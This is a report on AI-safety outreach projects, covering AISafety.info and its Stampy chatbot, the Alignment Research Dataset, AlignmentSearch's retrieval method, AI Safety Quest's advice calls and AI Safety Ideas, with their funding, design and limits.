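The site may matter more to people who give advice than to the newcomers they advise. At the launch, the team asked readers how likely they were to use the site within a year. One reader said they were unlikely to use it themselves, because they already knew many of the resources, but put the chance of sending it to someone else at 90%. A guide at AI Safety Quest later wrote that its advisers share AISafety.com more than any other resource, and that they could run about a third of their calls as a tour of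 the site. AI Safety Quest is one of AED's partner projects, so its advisers had more reason than most to know the site well. PauseAI's *Learn why AI safety matters* also recommends the site, though it lists AISafety.com and AISafety.world as separate resources.

None of these sources records how many visitors went on to join a group, win a grant or find a job. The team has treated low awareness as a problem to work on. For its annual hackathon, planned for 17–20 September 2026 at a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool, it wanted developers and designers, as well as people to do user research, contact particular communities and promote each resource page. Meals and accommodation would be free for participants, according to *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026*.

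## What became of the projects that answer questions and guide newcomers?

AED's directories work best for people who already know they want a course, a grant or a local group. Many newcomers have more basic questions, such as why anyone expects AI to be dangerous and whether someone with their skills could help. Two of AED's partner projects deal with these questions, AISafety.info in writing and AI Safety Quest by video call.

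### AISafety.info

Rob Miles started AISafety.info as an interactive FAQ about existential risk from AI. His volunteers call it Stampy too, a name they also use for a Discord bot and a chatbot. They adopted the AISafety.info address after people told them that the name Stampy wouldn't seem serious enough.

Most FAQs are either too long for readers to find their question or too short to include it. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* explains that the volunteers tried to avoid both problems with a page that opens on a few example questions. Clicking a question opens its answer and adds related questions to the page. Readers can also search by meaning rather than exact wording, and ask the editors for a new answer if nothing fits.

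Writers draft and edit the answers in Google Docs, and the team organises the collection in Coda. Each answer's document includes a list of related questions, which determines what readers see when they open the answer. AISafety.info's 2023 funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, listed Miles as quality control manager and Steven Kaas as leader of the writers. The writers posted round-ups of recent answers, such as *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations #2*, and asked readers what they wanted answered next.

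The team paid for much of this writing. Its first "distillation fellowship" offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. Rick Schwall of the funder Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens provided the money. By October 2023 the team had run two fellowships and had 280 answers on the site. It had received about $100,000 for fellowships, roughly half from Schwall's organisation and half from the Long-Term Future Fund. That is about $360 per published answer, though volunteers wrote some of the answers and the fellows also worked on hundreds of unpublished drafts.

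The team then announced the site to forum readers in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* and asked for criticism before Miles promoted it on his YouTube channel. One reader, who was not an AI expert, got stuck on the first section because it described AI systems as "increasingly capable" without saying what they were capable of. Another found that closing a question left all its related questions on the page, with no way to tell which belonged to which. The team accepted both points. The first was more serious because the site was meant for all audiences, and its introduction could confuse the people who most needed one.

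About 15,000 people had visited the site in the 30 days before the announcement, although Kaas thought little could be inferred from this figure about the longer term. The funding application also described how the site could do harm even if it became popular. It might convince readers that AI will be very powerful without convincing them that alignment is hard, and some of them might then want to build powerful AI.

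AED calls AISafety.info a "close partner project", and AED's main contribution to it seems to have been plex's time. The application credits him with "holding the project together" for two and a half years. According to *AISafety.info “How can I help?” FAQ*, he, Linda Linsefors and Severin Seehrich also supplied most of the ideas for a section on how to help. The team wrote the section when news coverage was bringing in more people than existing advisers, including AI Safety Quest, could handle.

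In March 2026 the project board listed the site as Active. The only request was for volunteers to suggest changes through the Google Doc link on each article. The team had hoped in 2023 to hire software developers and a chief executive, so its ambitions had probably shrunk. The new request is more realistic for volunteers, since anyone who spots an unclear paragraph can help without joining a team.

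### The Alignment Research Dataset

AISafety.info's chatbot draws on the Alignment Research Dataset, which began outside AED. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where small groups work on research projects, compiled it to study the field. *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), a draft of the dataset's user notes, dates version 1.0 to 4 June 2022.

Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, started from a bibliography made in early 2020 and added papers by hand. Their first count suggested that alignment papers on the preprint server arXiv had become rarer in recent years, while posts on the Alignment Forum were multiplying. They suspected they had missed the newer papers, so they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, then used it to score everything in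 arXiv's AI section. After they added the papers that scored above 75%, the count showed rapid growth instead of a decline. They had chosen the cutoff after skimming the results, so the size of the growth depends partly on their judgement, but the original decline clearly appeared because the collection was missing papers.

The team also grouped the papers and posts into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. They labelled the clusters AI agents, theoretical foundations, non-agentic tools such as language models, governance, and human values. The foundations cluster contained most of the field's seminal work but had little connection to the applied research. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) later used the five clusters to introduce the field's approaches. Kirchner and colleagues called their method comparatively unbiased, but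 noted that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about.

Volunteers from AISafety.info, working under the name StampyAI, then took over the collection. Their description of the download, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 14,271 documents, probably as of about August 2023. The sources include research papers, course readings, AISafety.info's own answers, selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and video channels. The volunteers also copied whole blogs, including OpenAI's research pages and the personal site of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. They warn people training language models that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to "doom and existential risk". The warning also matters for a chatbot that takes its answers from the same posts.

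A program called a scraper updates the collection by listing the items available from each source and downloading those not already in the database. A separate command then adds new or changed text to the index that the chatbot searches. StampyAI's instructions involve accounts with Coda, Google, OpenAI and two other companies, and some sources need their own code. A new maintainer would therefore have a lot to learn before fixing anything, which may be why the board was still advertising for one in March 2026.

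The public copy of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* had already fallen behind by then. In August 2024, the newest file in the download folder was about nine months old. The chatbot may have had newer material, because the scraper writes to a separate database first, but one user found that the bot lacked information about some of the organisations on AISafety.com's map and asked whether anyone was still updating it.

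When plex wrote that "we maintain" the dataset, he may have meant the AISafety.info volunteers rather than AED. He worked with both groups, and the dataset's description lists the volunteers as its maintainers. The dataset also wasn't among the ten projects AED claimed in 2024. The safer reading is that it is part of AISafety.info and that AED advertised for help with it.

### From AlignmentSearch to Stampy's chatbot

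In *Speed running everyone through the bad alignement bingo*, LessWrong user ArthurB offered a $5,000 prize for a conversational agent that could take newcomers through the common misunderstandings about alignment. Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, three students at McGill University in Montreal, responded with AlignmentSearch, the first version of the chatbot. AED did not help build it and only listed it on the board.

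In *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, the students describe a method called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant texts and gives them to a language model along with the question. One early user asked AlignmentSearch, "Why do people think AI is an existential risk?" The program went through these steps to answer it:

1. Before anyone asked a question, the program had split every text in the dataset into passages of about 220 tokens, or roughly 165 words. It attached the author and title to each passage, so that a search for a researcher's views would find passages that don't mention the researcher by name.
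2. An OpenAI model had converted each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. This cost about $50 for 1.2 gigabytes of text, which included all of LessWrong.
3. The program converted the user's question into a vector in the same way and retrieved the passages whose vectors were closest to it.
4. It sent those passages to ChatGPT with the question and instructions for citing sources, and ChatGPT wrote the answer.

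StampyAI's later index measures how close a passage is to a question by taking the dot product of their vectors. Each vector has 1,536 numbers, so the score for a question *q* and a passage *p* is *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*₁₅₃₆*p*₁₅₃₆. The passages with the highest scores go to the language model.

The answer to the example question was fluent and had citations, but it was not very good. It attributed the worry to a superintelligent system that improves itself and might turn people into paper clips, but didn't explain why a system would do that. It then defined technical AI safety research and remarked on how human power might grow safely, neither of which the user had asked about. Most likely, the retrieved passages covered these subjects and the model used them all. Retrieval finds passages that resemble the question, so it can return some that don't answer it.

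The students acknowledged that AlignmentSearch sometimes failed on basic questions, and expected a fuller dataset and better search to help. They also warned that users could easily trick it into producing nonsense. They judged its answers to be at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Bing, two much stronger systems at the time, but based this on their own impression rather than a test.

Miles's volunteers were also working on a chatbot. Their slides, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (13 April 2023), cite the same $5,000 bounty and describe the same combination of search and a language model. The students planned to contact the volunteers about combining the projects, and later sent AlignmentSearch users to Stampy's chatbot.

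The volunteers launched a prototype chatbot in December 2023, announced in the post *AI Safety Chatbot*. It built on AlignmentSearch and used a dataset that they had trimmed to favour quality over quantity. Users could choose between three levels of difficulty and hover over technical terms to see short definitions written by the team. The post calls the chatbot "a very early prototype" that might be inaccurate, but gives no error rate. Users could report mistakes through a form. Some apparently typed their feedback into the chat instead, and the team had logs of the chats but no process for finding the feedback in them.

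In the prototype, a language model always answered first, and the chatbot then suggested follow-up questions with human-written answers. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, Stampy now gives a human-written answer if the site has one and generates an answer only if it doesn't. This is clearly better for common questions and makes better use of the money spent on writers. The remaining errors will mostly be in answers to unusual questions, which no editor has covered. AISafety.info admits that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and advises readers to check the sources it cites, but newcomers will find it hard to tell whether a technical paper supports a summary of it.

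### AI Safety Quest

At AI Safety Quest, which AED incubated, guides called Navigators hold free calls with people who want to reduce the risk from AI but don't know where to start. AISafety.com's *Advisors* page describes their job as directing callers to the most relevant resources and communities.

AISafety.info recommends booking calls with both AI Safety Quest and 80,000 Hours, and says such calls last 30 minutes or an hour. It cautions that 80,000 Hours doesn't accept everyone but doesn't say the same of AI Safety Quest, so AI Safety Quest looks like the better choice for people with little experience.

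Chris Lons of AI Safety Quest reported that mentorship was among the services callers requested most often. A Navigator can't provide that in a single call. In 2024 AI Safety Quest tried to meet the demand by running a pilot with Sci.STEPS, a mentoring programme for young scientists. The pilot, Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS), matched newcomers with people already working in the field. Each pair met about six times over three months, and the mentees called the experience useful.

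The organisers wanted to repeat the pilot, but many of them took new jobs or started demanding projects. In autumn 2025 they announced in *Call for mentors from AI Safety and academia* that Sci.STEPS would take AI safety applicants into its own next season instead. There was enough demand, since the programmes usually had more mentees than mentors. Both programmes were free and nobody was paid, so the pilot depended on organisers who could leave whenever a better opportunity came up, and some organisers of a group that helps people find work in AI safety are likely to find such work themselves.

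AI Safety Quest was still active in March 2026 and was looking for a webmaster, a social media manager and a volunteer recruiter on the project board. The recruiter may matter most, because the number of calls depends on how many Navigators there are. AED's 2024 description of the service includes no figures for the calls held or for what callers did afterwards. Lons's comments describe what people ask for, from a Navigator's perspective, but don't show whether a call changes what anyone does next.

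### AI Safety Ideas

AI Safety Ideas was a separate project that served a similar purpose to AED's board but listed research questions instead of websites to build. In March 2022, Esben Kran of Apart Research, an AI safety research group, replied to a forum proposal called *There should be an AI safety project board*. He said his team was already testing a spreadsheet of this kind and designing a web version. Apart opened the site to the public later that year.

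The first ideas came from public sources such as Alignment Forum posts, and users could add their own. *AI Safety Ideas*, the launch announcement, describes plans for users to test hypotheses, post results and earn bounties. Apart also wanted to let trusted users vote down risky ideas and hide them until someone had reviewed them. Most of this did not exist yet, and Apart listed a lack of users among the risks.

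AI Safety Ideas has only slight links to AED. Apart thanked plex in the announcement and planned to use EigenKarma, a reputation system that AED later listed as a work in progress. The March 2026 board doesn't include AI Safety Ideas, though it lists a reading challenge with Kran as the contact. An opportunities page, *Explore the AI Safety Ideas Platform*, was still advertising the site in July 2025, but such listings often stay up long after a project has stopped.
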